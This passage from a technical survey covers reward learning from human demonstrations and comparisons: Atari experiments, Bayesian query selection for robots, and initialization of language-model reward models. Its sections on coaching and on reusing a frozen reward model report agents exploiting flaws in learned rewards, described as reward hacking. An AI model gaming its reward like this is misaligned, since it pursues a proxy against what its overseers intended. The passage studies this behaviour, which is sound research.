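3. The rater labels the pairs. In some experiments, the program adds the 1,000 automatic comparisons.
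4. The reward model trains on these pairs for 50,000 batches.
5. The agent trains on the demonstrations again for 60,000 batches. It needs this second round because Q-learning requires a reward for every demonstrated step, and the reward model can now supply one.
6. The agent plays for 100,000 steps and learns from the predicted rewards. The rater then labels new clips, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches. This cycle repeats 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps.

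The labelling rate halves after 5 million steps and drops to about a tenth of its initial value by the end.

The reward model receives the last four frames of the game, with the score blanked out, and returns a reward *r*(*o*) for that observation *o*. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the sum of the rewards in each clip, then gives the probability *P* that the rater prefers clip *c*<sub>1</sub> to clip *c*<sub>2</sub>. Ibarz and colleagues adjust this probability slightly:

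$$\tilde P=0.9\,P+0.05$$

The loss is −μ log *P̃* − (1 − μ) log(1 − *P̃*), where μ is 1 if the rater prefers *c*<sub>1</sub>, 0 if the rater prefers *c*<sub>2</sub>, and 0.5 for a tie. The adjustment from *P* to *P̃* assumes that the rater answers at random 10% of the time. Since *P̃* can't fall below 0.05, one mistaken label adds at most about 3 to the loss, so training distorts the model's rewards less to fit it.

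### What the demonstrations changed

In most experiments, the rater was a program that could read the hidden score and chose the clip with more points, so Ibarz and colleagues could run each condition three times under four labelling schedules: 6,800 labels, and a half, a quarter and a sixth of that number.

The table combines Ibarz and colleagues' results for the full schedule with Hester and colleagues' results for imitation alone and for agents that received the true score. "Both" means demonstrations and comparisons, including the automatic ones. Hester and colleagues report the best stretch of training, and Ibarz and colleagues report the score after 50 million steps, so small differences between the two sets of experiments mean little.

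| Game | Demonstrator's average | Imitation alone | Comparisons alone | Both | True score alone | True score and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,200 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,400 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 4 | 100 | 85 | 275 | 308 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 2,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,000 | 5,900 | – | 35,000 | 22,300 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,200 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 0 | 4,640 |
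| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,400 | 43,000 | no progress | 52,000 | 154 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,200 | 5,130 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 20,700 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,400 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,860 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which their combined method beats imitation. They claim seven of nine in the abstract. In the results, they report wins in eight games, all except Private Eye, and say that six of those wins held in every condition. In the discussion, they report seven wins with about 1,000 comparisons, which probably explains the figure in the abstract. In the table, the combined method beats imitation in all nine games, although the imitation scores come from separate runs.

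The agent beat the demonstrator much less often. Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play in Enduro and Pong. In Breakout, the agent's average score of 85 was slightly above the expert's best of 79. The expert scored far higher than the agent in the other six games.

Demonstrations were decisive in four games. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and additional labels did not help in Hero. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and 1,133 labels did better than agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set.

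In Enduro, which the expert played poorly, adding demonstrations lowered the agent's score from 1,600 with comparisons alone to 1,200 with both sources. More labels raised the score only if the agent had no demonstrations. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer had warned that demonstrations kept permanently in the buffer could pull the policy back towards poor play even when the comparisons favoured better play.

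Ibarz and colleagues tried to fix this by gradually phasing out the margin loss during training. The Enduro score improved, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye dropped as the loss faded. In those two games, the agent still depended on imitation long after it had started learning from the reward model. This doesn't show that the learned reward was wrong, because Hester and colleagues trained agents on the true score and saw a similar dependence. In the hardest exploration games, their agents drew on the demonstrations more often as training went on.

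The automatic comparisons raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, made no significant difference in most other games, and lowered the score in Breakout. A high score in Breakout depends on knocking a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and the expert never did this.

Automatic comparisons had the greatest effect in Private Eye. Without them, training on the rater's comparisons made the agent much worse than plain imitation. One possible reason is that points are rare in this game, so a rater who goes by the score calls most pairs a tie. An automatic comparison ranks the demonstration higher even when neither clip earns a point, so the reward model can learn to reward approaching a goal as well as reaching it. Asking the rater to compare two demonstration clips did not change performance.

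### Hours of human work

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person can label 750 pairs per hour. At that rate, the full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours and the half schedule of 3,400 takes four and a half, compared with at most 84 minutes for the demonstrations. They report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. To compare games, they put scores on a scale from random play to the best result in any condition. On this scale, the lowest score in any game with demonstrations, automatic comparisons and 3,400 labels was higher than the median score across games with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

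A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether people should use the labelling time to record more demonstrations instead. Ibarz and colleagues did not compare labelling and demonstrating for equal amounts of human time. Half the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them, so more recordings of the same kind might add little.

### People instead of a score-reading program

The same reviewer worried that the program's labels simply taught the agent the game's own reward in another form. Ibarz and colleagues note that 6,800 labels cover less than 1% of the agent's steps. They say DQfD would perform very poorly if it received the true reward that rarely, but they give no figures.

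They also hired contractors to label clips for agents that had demonstrations but no automatic comparisons. Human labels worked about as well as the program's in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, though each human result comes from a single run.

The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs. In simulations, errors at this rate did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also tried to coach the agent, which was a more general problem. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, although deaths don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. Christiano and colleagues had found that such coaching helped in Enduro, but here it often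 trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. Demonstrations guided exploration more reliably.

Some of these results are failures only by game score. If a rater minds the character dying, a cautious agent is partly what the rater wanted.

### Reusing the finished reward model

To test whether a finished reward model could train a new agent, Ibarz and colleagues took the model from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and used it to train an agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained in the usual way, although a model that had captured the task should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rewarded, a problem known as *reward hacking*.

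In normal training, raters see such behaviour once the agent does it often, and their labels correct the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in performance, especially with noisy labels, but persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. It appeared in the same three games where automatic comparisons helped most. The good scores in those games came from the whole process of playing and labelling, and training on the final reward model alone could not reproduce them.

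### Better exploration or a better reward?

Demonstrations helped in several games, but the experiments do not establish whether they improved exploration or the reward. Even without automatic comparisons, demonstrations affect the reward model, because the first clips the rater sees come from an agent that already imitates the expert. Automatic comparisons affect the reward model directly, but Ibarz and colleagues did not test them on an agent without imitation training.

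The agents in the last two columns of the table received the true score, so they had no reward to learn. Demonstrations still raised their scores from 0 to 4,640 in Montezuma's Revenge, from 154 to 42,500 in Private Eye and from 22,300 to 106,000 in Hero. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that demonstrations would help in these games even with a perfect reward, so much of their benefit probably comes from exploration.

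In Q\*bert, by contrast, demonstrations made almost no difference when the agent trained on the true score, but they raised its score from 5,800 to 14,000 when it trained on a learned reward. This suggests that they helped the agent learn the reward. Demonstrations also helped without automatic comparisons, perhaps partly because they gave the rater more informative clips.

In Seaquest, demonstrations helped greatly when the agent was trained on the true score, but not when it was trained on a learned reward. The player steers a submarine that must surface for air, and the agent never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the ends of games from the agent and replaced them with a small penalty, which the agent could outweigh by staying down and shooting more enemies. The comparisons also did not show how much more bringing divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies.

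T-REX, the method from the previous section that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, comes close to the missing condition because it doesn't train the policy to imitate. It failed in Hero and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where it learned from novice players whose best score was 2,600. But it scored higher than the combined method of Ibarz and colleagues in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, even though Brown and colleagues point out that the combined method's demonstrations were 38 times better on average than T-REX's. Although the comparison uses T-REX's best runs, this suggests that demonstrations can supply a useful reward without imitation, except in games where the agent also needs them to find its way.

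### Later work on automatic comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues decided in advance to use demonstrations first and most of the comparisons later. Jeon and colleagues tested this order in eight simple grid worlds by letting the learner choose which kind of data to request. Demonstrations were better early on, when the learner had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining the reward estimate.

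In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) examined what demonstrations should be compared against in automatic comparisons. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, mostly robot locomotion and driving. Labelling demonstrations as preferable to random behaviour worked better than labelling them as preferable to other imperfect attempts. The resulting rewards tracked the true reward less closely than rewards learned from preference comparisons did, but agents trained on them reached nearly expert level in one task, which used a simulated humanoid. Combining all six kinds of feedback by averaging their reward models did not reliably help. The combined model matched the best single kind in one locomotion task but was no better than the average kind in another.

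Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, argue that an agent may forget what only the demonstrations contain if it trains on them first and on comparisons afterwards. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps both kinds of data in the reward model's loss throughout training. It also continues to rank demonstrations above the agent's behaviour as that behaviour changes, whereas Ibarz and colleagues made automatic comparisons only with the agent's initial play. For a demonstration *d* and the agent's trajectories τ<sub>1</sub>, …, τ<sub>n</sub>, the likelihood is

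$$\frac{e^{\beta R(d)}}{e^{\beta R(d)}+\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}$$

where *R* is the total reward. With a single trajectory, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the demonstrations come with a ranking, lower-ranked demonstrations join the sum. In tests with simulated feedback, LEOPARD outperformed a method that first learned a reward from demonstrations and then refined it with comparisons.

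However, LEOPARD assumes that demonstrations remain better than anything the agent does. In Enduro, this would have been false once the agent overtook the expert, and every later automatic comparison could have trained the reward model to score the worse play higher. LEOPARD's experiments were unlikely to expose this problem, because the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward.

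## Demonstrations as a prior belief that questions refine in robotics

The Atari agents learned from thousands of comparisons and 50 million steps of play. Someone teaching a robot arm may have half an hour, enough for one demonstration and about fifteen comparisons, so each comparison should settle something that the demonstration left open. Bayesian methods make this possible by keeping a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) proposed one such method, DemPref. Demonstrations shape the belief. The program then asks questions, each a comparison that it selects, and the answers narrow the belief. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) changed how DemPref chooses its questions.

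### The posterior over reward weights

To keep the set of candidate rewards manageable, the researcher picks a few *features*, measurable quantities such as the gripper's distance from the goal or its height above the table. The reward of a trajectory τ is then a weighted sum:

$$r(\tau)=\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)=\theta_1\phi_1(\tau)+\dots+\theta_k\phi_k(\tau)$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub>(τ) is the total of feature *i* along the trajectory, and only the weights θ are unknown. Both teams keep the weights bounded by limiting the length of θ to 1.

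The *prior* *b*(θ) is the belief before any data. The usual choice is a flat prior, which treats all weight vectors alike. Suppose the person gives demonstrations *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>n</sub> and then answers *m* questions, choosing trajectory *c<sub>j</sub>* from the set *C<sub>j</sub>* each time. The *posterior*, the belief after the data, is

$$b(\theta\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;b(\theta)\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}e^{\beta_D\,\theta\cdot\phi(d_i)}\;\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{e^{\beta_C\,\theta\cdot\phi(c_j)}}{\sum_{\tau\in C_j}e^{\beta_C\,\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}}$$

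The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to sum to one. β<sub>D</sub> and β<sub>C</sub> are the rationality coefficients for demonstrations and comparisons. The first product turns the flat prior into a coarse belief, and each answered question multiplies that belief by one more factor.

An example with invented numbers has two features, progress towards a goal and clearance from an obstacle, and three candidate weight vectors. Both coefficients are 1. The demonstration has feature totals (3, 1), so its reward is 3, 3 and 1 under the three candidates. The exponentials of these rewards are 20.1, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives the belief after the demonstration. The program then asks the person to choose between trajectory X, with feature totals (4, 0), and trajectory Y, with feature totals (2, 6). The person chooses Y.

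| Candidate weights (goal, clearance) | Prior | After the demonstration | Probability of choosing Y | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only (1, 0) | 0.333 | 0.468 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Both (0.8, 0.6) | 0.333 | 0.468 | 0.881 | 0.776 |
| Clearance only (0, 1) | 0.333 | 0.063 | 0.998 | 0.119 |

The demonstration makes the third candidate unlikely but cannot distinguish between the first two, which the answer does. Without the demonstration, the same answer would have left the candidates with probabilities of 0.06, 0.44 and 0.50. The third candidate would have been slightly ahead, even though it is wrong if the person cares about both features.

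Both teams simplify the formula by leaving out the denominator of the Boltzmann likelihood for demonstrations. The limit on the length of θ keeps rewards from growing without bound, but the resulting belief is still distorted. If every possible trajectory had the same clearance, a demonstration would provide no evidence about the value of clearance, yet the formula would still raise the weight on clearance. As demonstrations accumulate, the belief also settles on weights proportional to the demonstrations' feature totals, even if the true weights are different.

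### How DemPref uses a demonstration

Palan and colleagues wanted each kind of data to make up for a weakness in the other. People find it hard to steer an arm with many joints, so their demonstrations are often poor. They also may not want the robot to copy them. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did. Comparisons avoid both problems, but a learner that starts from a flat prior needs many of them to find the right region of weights.

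DemPref therefore gives demonstrations much less weight than comparisons. Palan and colleagues set β<sub>D</sub> to 0.1 and β<sub>C</sub> to 5. Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 and 1 in most of their experiments. In both cases, a given difference in reward counts fifty times as much in a comparison as in a demonstration. The researchers chose these values by hand and did not measure how reliable their users were.

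In the full version of DemPref, Palan and colleagues also include the demonstration in the questions, as a third option beside two new trajectories. They add it because the program has to search a huge space of possible movements for two informative trajectories and can get stuck on two poor ones. If the person prefers one of the new trajectories, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. The person also ranks all three options instead of just picking the best, and the model treats the ranking as a choice among three followed by a choice between the remaining two. In simulations, ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five.

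Palan and colleagues tested the demonstration prior on its own in three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft, and reaching for a goal with the arm of a Fetch robot. A program with known weights simulated the person. They measured learning by the average cosine similarity between the weights in the belief and the true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. With one demonstration, ten questions produced the same similarity as 30 questions without one in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching. The paper describes runs of 25 questions, so the first two figures must come from longer runs or from extrapolation.

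More demonstrations did not always help. Three worked better than one in the landing task and early in the driving task. In the reaching task, three worked worse than one but still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute the reaching result to low-quality demonstrations, since reaching is harder to demonstrate. But a planning program that knew the true weights produced the demonstrations, so human error was not the cause. The missing denominator may have contributed, because each additional demonstration pulls the belief further towards the demonstrations' feature totals.

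Keeping the demonstration among the options helped most when the demonstration was poor. The researchers generated 100 demonstrations for each of two tasks and tested the best and the worst. With the worst one in the driving task, the program learned more from ten questions that included the stored trajectory than from 25 without it. With the best one, it learned about as much from ten such questions as from 20 without the trajectory.

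Fifteen people then trained a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, and inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. Many struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. After watching the trained robot in a changed setting, they rated DemPref better at the task and said they would rather use it again (p = 0.02 for both). The robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the goal. Its reward put so much weight on avoiding the block that moving past it was not worthwhile when the block was closer than in training.

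The participants did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained that each question took 45 seconds to generate. The study left out the stored demonstration, so only simulations support that part of the method. The study also had no group that answered questions without demonstrating, so it shows that 15 questions helped more than four extra demonstrations, but not that the one remaining demonstration was necessary.

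### Questions that people can answer

One participant had trouble understanding the questions. Bıyık and colleagues trace this problem to *volume removal*, the rule for choosing questions. Each answer shrinks the belief's total before rescaling, and the rule favours questions likely to shrink it most. In the example above, choosing Y reduces the total from 1 to 0.53. The question removes 0.498 on average over the two possible answers.

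Now suppose the program shows trajectory X twice. The person has to guess, so either answer halves the probability of every candidate and removes 0.5. The pointless question therefore scores slightly higher than the useful one, although rescaling the probabilities restores exactly the old belief. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always achieves the highest possible expected volume removal. Options that differ but seem equally good to the person score nearly as high and are just as hard to choose between.

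Their alternative is to choose the question with the highest expected *information gain*:

$$I=H(\text{answer}\mid\text{belief})-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid\theta)\big]$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a question with two options, it is 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if the answer is certain. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's true weights were known, so it measures how hard the choice is for the person. The best questions have answers that the program cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. The question about X and Y scores 0.997 − 0.495, or about 0.50 bits. Showing X twice scores 1 − 1 = 0.

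Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks with 100 randomly generated reward functions each. In all four, the robot learned faster with information gain and received fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. They also tested an "about equal" button, which they modeled with a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person can notice. When δ is 1 and the two rewards are equal, the modeled person presses the button 46% of the time and chooses each trajectory 27% of the time. The button improved learning under both rules, but information gain still performed better.

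In studies with people, 15 participants answered questions about two simulated tasks, driving and a robot tossing an object into baskets, and 12 others answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. Each participant saw 15 questions from each rule in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour produced by the reward learned from those questions. These studies compared ways of asking questions, so they did not measure how much a demonstration adds.

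### Demonstrations first, and when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues also give a reason to ask for demonstrations before comparisons. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, because the program does not choose it, but the program can aim later questions at whatever remains uncertain. In the worked example, the demonstration nearly rules out the third candidate, so the program can use its question to separate the other two.

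From this, Bıyık and colleagues derive a theorem that, under the Boltzmann model, collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. The argument is sound for a single question. For a series of questions, the proof also requires that picking the best next question each time gives at least as much total information as the series chosen without the demonstration. They acknowledge elsewhere that this one-step approach has no guarantee for information gain.

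The order made only a small difference in their simulations, which used one demonstration and 15 questions. Starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but leaving it out did far more harm than using it later, especially in the first few questions. The researchers used a single demonstration because the order had very little effect when they added more. Later work found that starting with demonstrations is not always best.

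The researcher controls when the program stops by setting a penalty for each question, in the same units as information gain. The program asks the question with the highest gain minus penalty, and stops when even that difference is negative. In the example, asking about X and Y a second time would yield only 0.22 bits, because the first answer has already resolved most of the uncertainty. If each question has a penalty of 0.3 bits and no other question is available, the program asks once and stops.

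Looking only one question ahead is enough here. If the answers depend only on the person's weights, earlier answers can't increase the expected information from a later question, so a question that isn't worth its cost now won't be worth it later. In simulations, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. Setting the cost is difficult in practice because someone has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth. Bıyık and colleagues tuned the cost on 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others.

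### When a feature is missing

The posterior can only capture preferences that the features can express. If the person cares about keeping a cup upright and no feature measures its angle, no choice of weights can express that. The space of weights has to stay small, because the program represents the belief by a sample of weight vectors. The update also assumes the researcher knows how noisy the person's choices are. Bıyık and colleagues relax this assumption by learning the noise parameters along with the weights. When they did this for δ, learning slowed somewhat, but the "about equal" button still helped.

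*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that learns what matters directly from the robot's situation. To turn each demonstration into comparisons automatically, the method makes smoothly distorted copies of it and trains the network to score the original higher. People can also give *corrections* by pushing the arm during part of a movement. The network learns to score the corrected part above both the robot's original movement and distorted copies of the correction. It learns from ordinary comparisons using the Bradley–Terry loss.

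The total loss adds the losses for the three kinds of data. The number of comparisons generated from each kind determines its influence, and Mehta and Losey gave all three equal importance. Instead of computing a full posterior, they train three networks and use the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. The program can then choose questions by information gain as before, favouring pairs on which each network is confident but the networks disagree.

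A comparison of this method with DemPref used 500 simulated users, each of whom gave one demonstration and answered ten questions. The true reward depended on three features. DemPref did better when it was given all three. When one was missing, the neural method did better, and DemPref's behaviour got worse with more answers because it attributed choices that depended on the missing feature to the other two. Adding questions to the demonstration improved results, and questions chosen by information gain worked better than random ones.

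Another simulation compared different mixtures of data, giving each method six inputs in total. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons gave the best results. But demonstrations and comparisons without corrections did worse than corrections alone, so the full mixture's success doesn't show that demonstrations and comparisons are enough. Mehta and Losey attribute the advantage of corrections to their timing, since each one responds to the robot's latest attempt.

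Fifteen people also taught a physical arm, with five people on each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the user, and scooping and pouring. Each participant used the unified method and three others, again with six inputs per method. The unified method came closer to the intended movement than the method of Ibarz and colleagues in all three tasks, but six inputs are far too few for the latter, which was designed for thousands of comparisons. Participants also preferred the unified method to that of Ibarz and colleagues, but did not significantly prefer it to a simpler method that copied their demonstrations. Mehta and Losey note that the two preferred methods took about 10 minutes to train, while the others took more than 15, which may have influenced the ratings.

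A drawback of giving up hand-chosen features is that the distorted copies all lie close to the demonstration, so they contain little evidence about very different movements. Mehta and Losey also assume that people's inputs are better than the alternatives on average. They give the counterexample of a teacher who can't reach across the table and therefore always stops the arm short of the goal. They suggest that comparisons might correct this bias, but did not test this.

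### Neural rewards since 2025

Recent work keeps the neural reward but combines the evidence in different ways. LEOPARD, the method of Brown and colleagues, fits one reward to both kinds of data, while Metz and colleagues averaged separate reward models. Unlike multiplying likelihoods, averaging gives a model full weight in scoring a behaviour even when its data on that behaviour is poor. It also requires the models to score behaviour on the same scale.

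Metz and colleagues therefore also tried giving more weight to models with lower estimated uncertainty. This did not solve the problem, and they suspect the uncertainty estimates were unreliable. In preliminary tests, selected combinations of feedback worked better than all six kinds together.

Their experiments also bear on the assumption that the noise level is known. When they added noise to the simulated feedback in two locomotion tasks, agreement with the true reward fell more for rewards learned from comparisons than for those learned from demonstrations, though the latter started with lower agreement. A rationality coefficient set for one kind of data may therefore be wrong for another. Both LEOPARD and the experiments of Metz and colleagues used simulated feedback, so neither shows how well these methods work with the mistakes people actually make.

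*Residual Reward Models* (2025) applies a simpler form of prior to neural rewards. It starts with a reward function as a first guess and uses comparisons to learn a second function, the residual, which corrects the first function's errors. The first guess could be a reward fitted to demonstrations. However, a single function doesn't include a measure of how far to trust it, whereas DemPref's belief would show which weights the demonstrations had left uncertain.

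*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) studies how to choose informative questions when the reward is a neural network, and compares chosen questions with random ones on 12 simulated tasks. For recordings of real robots, the program generates the comparisons by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one and marking the success as better. Like a demonstration contrast, this needs no rater, but someone must have recorded which attempts succeeded.

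## Starting a language-model reward model from demonstration-trained weights

A language-model reward model has billions of weights, too many to maintain a probability distribution over them as DemPref does. Developers instead take the cruder approach of starting comparison training from a network already trained on demonstrations. The starting weights act somewhat like a prior belief, because the comparisons determine how far training moves the weights from there. Unlike a prior, the starting weights include no measure of uncertainty.

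### From next-token probabilities to one score

A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, at each token. The vector summarizes the text up to that point, and an output layer converts it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers remove this output layer and attach a *value head*, which returns a single number:

$$r(x,y)=v\cdot h(x,y)$$

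Here *h*(*x*, *y*) is the vector at the last token of the response, and *v* is a list of weights, one for each number in the vector. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) and *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both use this design. Askell and colleagues also add a marker to the end of every text and read the score there, which improved accuracy. They suggest that one or two extra words can reverse the meaning of a statement, so the network needs a signal that the text has ended.

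The value head is new, so its initial scores are arbitrary. All the other weights come from the starting network, or *checkpoint*. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on *v* · (*h*(*x*, *A*) − *h*(*x*, *B*)), the difference between the two replies' vectors, weighted by *v*. Suppose SFT on polite emails has trained the network to represent whether a reply apologizes, because this helps predict the next sentence. A few comparisons may then be enough to give apologies a positive weight. Without that representation, the network has to learn to detect apologies from the comparisons, as well as learning that raters like them. Demonstrations can therefore affect the reward even though the loss contains only comparisons.

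Ranking responses by the probability a demonstration-trained network assigns them shows how well it separates good responses from bad before it is trained on comparisons. Askell and colleagues trained some models to imitate the better text in each pair and others, as reward models, to distinguish the better text from the worse. The two approaches did about equally well at identifying correct computer programs and predicting the last word of a passage. The reward models did far better on summaries that people had ranked and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a story.

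Askell and colleagues conclude that comparisons help most when answers differ by degree, and little when an answer is simply right or wrong. They caution that their imitation models had an unusually strong start on the programming task because they had already been trained on a great deal of Python code. For tasks like summarization, however, demonstration-trained weights seem to provide useful features but not the ranking of answers.

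### Pretrained or instruction-tuned checkpoints

A *pretrained* checkpoint has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. An *instruction-tuned* checkpoint has also gone through SFT on demonstrations of how to follow requests, and often some preference training.

Early projects mostly started their reward models from demonstration-trained checkpoints. In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from their SFT model and added a randomly initialized head. Ouyang and colleagues describe the same recipe for InstructGPT, but their final reward model started from a version of GPT-3 that they had trained on public language-understanding datasets. They call this choice mostly historical and report similar results when starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) started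 from checkpoints of the chat model so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the policy. They worried that it might otherwise favour invented facts.

The amounts of data make the InstructGPT result less surprising. Zeng, Viano and colleagues report that Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. InstructGPT's demonstrations, which covered 13,000 prompts, are tiny by comparison, and a pretrained model has probably already learned to represent most of what makes an email polite.

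Results from 2025 also suggest that a reward model can do well without an instruction-tuned start. Dou and colleagues trained the same policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, with each of several reward models and averaged its results on 20 benchmarks. The policy scored 56.49 before this training. It reached 57.82 with InternLM2-Reward-7B, which started from an SFT checkpoint, and 57.92 with Skywork-Reward-8B, which started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. It reached 59.73 with an ordinary reward model that they trained starting from a pretrained InternLM2.5 model.

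The starting checkpoint may not explain these differences. The reward models were also trained on different comparisons and built on different generations of the underlying network, and Dou and colleagues drew the prompts for their own comparisons mainly from the same public collections as their reinforcement learning prompts. A direct test would train two reward models on identical comparisons, one starting from the pretrained version of a network and the other from its instruction-tuned version. The InstructGPT check is the only result described here that comes close to that design.

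### Pretraining on public rankings

A reward model can learn from judgments that people have already left on the internet before it is trained on purpose-made comparisons. Askell and colleagues call this *preference-model pretraining* and place it between ordinary pretraining and the final training on comparisons. They built millions of pairs from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits. They looked for Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism and labelled the restored text as better, which produced 1.4 million pairs. Stack Exchange supplied about 70% of the full mixture.

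They then trained the models on seven smaller datasets, covering summaries, HellaSwag and five kinds of ethical judgment. With only 500 comparisons, the extra stage clearly improved the average accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but it did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the larger models still benefited, but less. The extra stage helped even though the internet data often had little in common with the final task.

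The form of the pretraining data also mattered. In *ranked* pretraining, the model learns to score text A above text B. For *binary* pretraining, Askell and colleagues split each such pair into two:

- A with the label "good" beats A with the label "bad".
- B with the label "bad" beats B with the label "good".

Both sides of each new pair contain the same text, so the model learns to recognize good and bad text without having to place every text on one scale. Accuracy on the final tasks was higher with binary pretraining than with ranked pretraining, by an average of 5 percentage points after 500 comparisons and 2 points after 5,000.

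Askell and colleagues think a ranking learned from one source can make it harder to learn the next. For example, a Reddit reader may rank comments by wit, while a rater of summaries cares about accuracy, so the model has to unlearn its first ranking. They tested this explanation with 676 artificial symbols in a random order. Models first learned a scrambled version of the order and then the correct one. The more scrambled the first version, the more comparisons the models needed afterwards, and after the heaviest scrambling they did worse than a model with no such pretraining. Binary pretraining worked about as well as pretraining on a moderately scrambled order. It is therefore a safe choice when the final ranking is unknown, though a closely matching ranking would be a better start.

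A person wrote the better text in each pair, so it can also serve as a demonstration for the model to imitate. Askell and colleagues added an imitation loss to the comparison loss during the extra pretraining stage, weighting the two equally. Pretraining on the comparison loss alone helped when the final dataset was very small, but with more data it was worse than skipping the stage. Pretraining on the imitation loss alone made almost no difference. Using both losses consistently reduced the number of comparisons needed later. They suspect that with the comparison loss alone, the model learns shortcuts such as judging a text by its length, and that having to predict the text forces it to keep richer features.

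They also tried replacing the worse text in each Reddit pair with text written by a language model, which turns the pair into a demonstration contrast. Starting from weights trained on these contrasts gave significantly better results on HellaSwag, somewhat better results on summaries, and mixed results on ethical judgments. All the wrong answers in HellaSwag are machine-written, so the contrasts may simply have taught the model to recognize machine-written text.

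### Rewards learned from demonstration contrasts

A reward model can also start from weights that have learned to score demonstrations above the policy's own responses. Both the features and the value head then carry information from the demonstrations. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, and Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, train reward models this way. They alternate between training the policy to raise the current reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and training the reward model on comparisons between each demonstration and a new response from the policy.

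The two methods update the reward model differently. Li, Li and colleagues use the single-sample update from the first section, which is proportional to ∇*r*(*x*, *y*) − ∇*r*(*x*, *y′*), where *y′* is the policy's response. Zeng, Liu and colleagues instead use the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)$$

What this loss teaches can be worked out exactly. Let π<sub>E</sub> be the expert's distribution and π the policy that wrote *y′*. With unlimited data, the best score for each response is

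$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where *c*(*x*) is any constant for that prompt. If π is the reference policy, this is the same log-ratio that gave the reward gap between A and B in the student example. In this ideal case, demonstration contrasts recover the whole reward, apart from its scale and the constant.

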